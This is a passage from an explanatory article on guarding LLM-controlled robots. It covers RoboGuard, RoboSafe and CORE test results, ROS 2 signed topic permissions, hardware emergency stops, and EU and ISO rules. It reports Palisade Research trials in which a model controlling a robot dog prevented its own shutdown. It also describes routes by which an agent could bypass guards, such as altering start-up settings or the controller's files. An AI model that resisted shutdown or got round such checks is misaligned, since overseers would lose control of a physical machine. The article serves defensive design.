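RoboGuard halved the rate of harm in this test, compared with a reduction of about 97% in its developers' simulation. The tasks may partly explain the difference. A rule about where a robot may go does little to stop it from heating the wrong object, and someone has to give RoboGuard general rules that cover kitchen hazards. The measures also differed, since Ravichandran and colleagues counted unsafe plans that the robot carried out, while Wang and colleagues counted harmful outcomes.

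In 82% of the dangerous runs, RoboGuard never intervened. Wang and colleagues suggest that it still prevented harm by making the planner try again, but this doesn't fully fit their numbers. Even if every intervention in the other 18% of runs had prevented harm, the rate of harm would have fallen only from 47.7% to 29.8%, but it fell to 23.9%. The remaining six percentage points must have another cause, such as chance differences between runs or interventions that the count missed.

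RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it blocked 91% of safe instructions. The robot completed 65% of safe tasks without a guard and 11% with RoboSafe. AgentSpec wrongly blocked only 3% of safe instructions and left the completion rate almost unchanged, but stopped only about a quarter of the harm. An operator would probably switch off a guard that refused nine in ten safe requests, so RoboSafe's low rate of harm would be hard to achieve in practice.

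Giving a guard the camera image made it less effective. When Wang and colleagues added the image to Llama Guard's check of the plan, the share of dangerous runs in which it never intervened rose from 44% to 66%. They suspect the ordinary household objects in the image made the request look harmless. A second guard, EMBGuard, had the same problem.

### Checks that run while the robot moves

A robot's surroundings can change after RoboGuard has approved a plan, for example if somebody puts cones across a corridor. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, CORE, that watches for such changes and adjusts the robot's speed and direction directly.

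CORE's vision-language model lists the safe and unsafe areas in the camera image. It might list the floor as safe, but the area around a wet-floor sign or the gap between two traffic cones as unsafe. Other software locates these areas in the image, uses depth measurements to place them on a grid of the floor, and calculates *h*, the robot's distance from the edge of the safe area, which is positive inside that area and negative outside it.

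The robot's normal controller then proposes a velocity, and CORE chooses the closest velocity that satisfies

rate of change of *h* ≥ −0.25 *h*

If *h* is in metres and time in seconds, the robot may approach the edge at no more than a quarter of the remaining distance per second. Suppose the controller commands the robot to drive straight at a line of cones at 1 metre a second. Six metres away, the limit is 1.5 metres a second, so CORE changes nothing. At two metres it slows the robot to 0.5 metres a second, and at 40 centimetres to 0.1. If the robot drives alongside the cones, *h* doesn't shrink and CORE doesn't change its speed. Unlike RoboGuard's algorithm, this method makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule.

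In 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area, CORE prevented 28 of 30 unsafe movements and allowed 29 of 30 safe ones. A version that wrote its rules before seeing the place prevented only five of the unsafe movements. Ordinary obstacle avoidance prevented none, because a robot can fit easily between two cones.

The developers also tested CORE in a laboratory on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. CORE handled 13 of 15 unsafe trials and 13 of 15 safe trials correctly. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for each rate runs from about 62% to 96%, and it should be wider because each task was repeated five times. Most errors occurred because CORE misjudged where a hazard was or failed to recognise an object.

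CORE's model takes about four seconds to analyse an image. A robot moving at 1 metre a second travels about four metres in that time. The speed calculation is fast, but it can only respond to hazards that the model has already found. In some of the simulated failures, the model recognised the danger too late. A smaller model took about two seconds, but it identified unsafe areas correctly in only 67% of test images, compared with 85% for the larger one.

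The developers also calculate that CORE should keep at least 90% of journeys safe, if their estimate of how often it detects hazards is correct. This figure is useful for comparing designs, but a robot that made 20 journeys a day could enter an unsafe area on two of them without breaking the guarantee.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) raises the further problem that a robot that can do many kinds of tasks may need a guard with an equally broad understanding of safety. Such a guard would probably contain its own large model and make some of the same mistakes as the planner. Barez argues for simpler limits that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

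### Signed permissions in ROS 2

A guard is useful only if the planner cannot bypass it. ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software, can prevent such a bypass. Its components exchange messages over named channels called topics. The camera component might publish images on one topic and the motion controller wheel speeds on another. Unless ROS 2's security features are enabled, any component on the robot's network can normally publish on any topic, including the one for wheel speeds.

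With security on, each component works within an "enclave", which has six files. Three establish its identity and three define its permissions. The permissions work as follows:

1. The robot's owner creates a signing authority, which consists of a private key for signing and a public certificate for checking signatures.
2. The owner lists the topics that the component may read or publish on, and signs the list with the private key.
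3. When the component starts, it presents its identity certificate and the signed list to the other components.
4. The other components check the signatures against their own copies of the certificates, and grant only the access on the list.

The other components therefore reject a list that the component has edited itself, and even an authorised change needs a new signature, as ROS 2's *Setting access controls* explains. ROS 2's *Deployment Guidelines* tell owners to keep the private key inside their organisation and send the robot only the files it needs. They also warn that if the owner loses the key, nobody can change the permissions. An agent on the robot does not have the key either, so it cannot validly extend its own rights.

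The owner can use these permissions to make every plan pass through a guard. The following arrangement would suit the robot that checks the lights:

| Component | May read | May publish |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and mapping | Camera images | Map |
| Language-model planner | Request, map | Proposed plan |
| Guard | Map, proposed plan | Approved plan |
| Motion controller | Approved plan | Wheel speeds |

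The planner cannot publish an approved plan or set a wheel speed, and the motion controller never reads the proposed plan. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, at least for messages sent over ROS 2.

However, the permissions cover channels, not the content of messages. If the guard wrongly approves a plan to enter the storeroom, ROS 2 delivers it to the motion controller as a valid message on a permitted topic. The permissions also let the motion controller publish any wheel speed, including a dangerous one. Another check has to limit speeds and destinations.

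The permissions also don't control what a program does elsewhere on the robot's computer. Ubuntu's *Robotics security* contrasts them with AppArmor, a Linux tool that restricts which files and other resources a program can use. A planner that can write to the motion controller's program files might change how the controller behaves without publishing a message, so the operating system has to protect those files separately.

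Owners can weaken the protection when they set it up. An enclave can contain several processes, and if the planner is in the same enclave as the motion controller, it also gets the right to set wheel speeds. Many owners use the same authority for identities and permissions, so anyone who steals its key can both create a new component and authorise it.

ROS 2 starts with security off by default, which makes experiments easier. Even after the owner turns it on, a component without valid security files still starts unsecured unless the owner has chosen strict enforcement (Fazzari, 2019, *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*). Secured components don't communicate with it, so one misconfigured component is usually just cut off from the rest. But if all of them start unsecured, they communicate freely and the signed lists have no effect. An agent that can change the robot's start-up settings therefore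 has indirect write access to the policy, even though it cannot sign anything. The owner should keep those settings, the certificates and the permission files where the agent can only read them.

### An emergency stop the agent cannot change

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* concludes from related software-only tests that unclear instructions about whether the task or the shutdown takes priority are a simpler explanation than a drive to survive.

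If the explanation is right, clearer instructions will make such behaviour less common. But an emergency stop has to work even when the instructions are unclear or the model doesn't follow them, so it should not depend on software the agent can write to.

A stop button meets this condition if it is wired to a circuit that cuts power to the motors, but not if it only sends a message to the robot's main computer and the agent can change the program that receives the message. Cutting the power can also be dangerous, because a robot dog may collapse and a wheeled robot may roll down a ramp. Brakes that close when they lose power keep the wheeled robot from rolling. A separate safety controller can lower the robot dog to the floor and then cut the power. The agent must not be able to change that controller's program or settings, or to restart the robot after a stop.

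Even a stop button that works perfectly leaves some danger, because people take time to react. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 1.5 metres if the person beside it needs a second to press the button. If it then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it travels another 1.1 metres (1.5² ÷ 2) before stopping, or 2.6 metres in total. Someone standing two metres in front of it would have to rely on the robot's automatic checks.

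### Law, standards and official guidance

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop device that works at all times, whatever mode the machine is in. Releasing the device must allow a restart but not trigger one. The main exceptions are hand-held machines and machines for which such a device would not reduce the risk.

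Manufacturers must also identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine has to collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. Under these requirements, if a robot's agent altered the shutdown program, the manufacturer should have prevented the change and the machine should have recorded it.

The regulation has further rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. They may not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Settings or rules that a machine generates for itself, including while it learns, must not create a hazard. It is less clear how these rules apply to a robot whose language model stays the same after sale but writes a new plan for every request, so that the robot's behaviour varies widely. A cautious manufacturer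 would define the permitted tasks and areas anyway and enforce those limits outside the model.

ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, requires an emergency stop that overrides the robot's other controls and stays in effect until a person resets it. The 2025 edition also covers cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety. But the standard doesn't directly cover a robot that patrols a hospital or helps in a home. Barez considers these the harder cases, because nobody can list in advance everything a robot will meet in a kitchen or a ward. He adds that the courts have not yet tested who is liable when an AI-powered robot injures someone.

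In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and cyber security agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, non-binding advice on using AI with the computers that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations. The agencies advise against relying on large language models for safety decisions, and want people to remain responsible for those decisions. They also ask operators to plan for the AI's failure, so that the equipment can fail safely or keep running without it. An operator who followed this advice could still use RoboGuard or CORE as an extra check, but both rely on a language model to decide what is dangerous, so neither could replace a fixed speed limit or a wired emergency stop.
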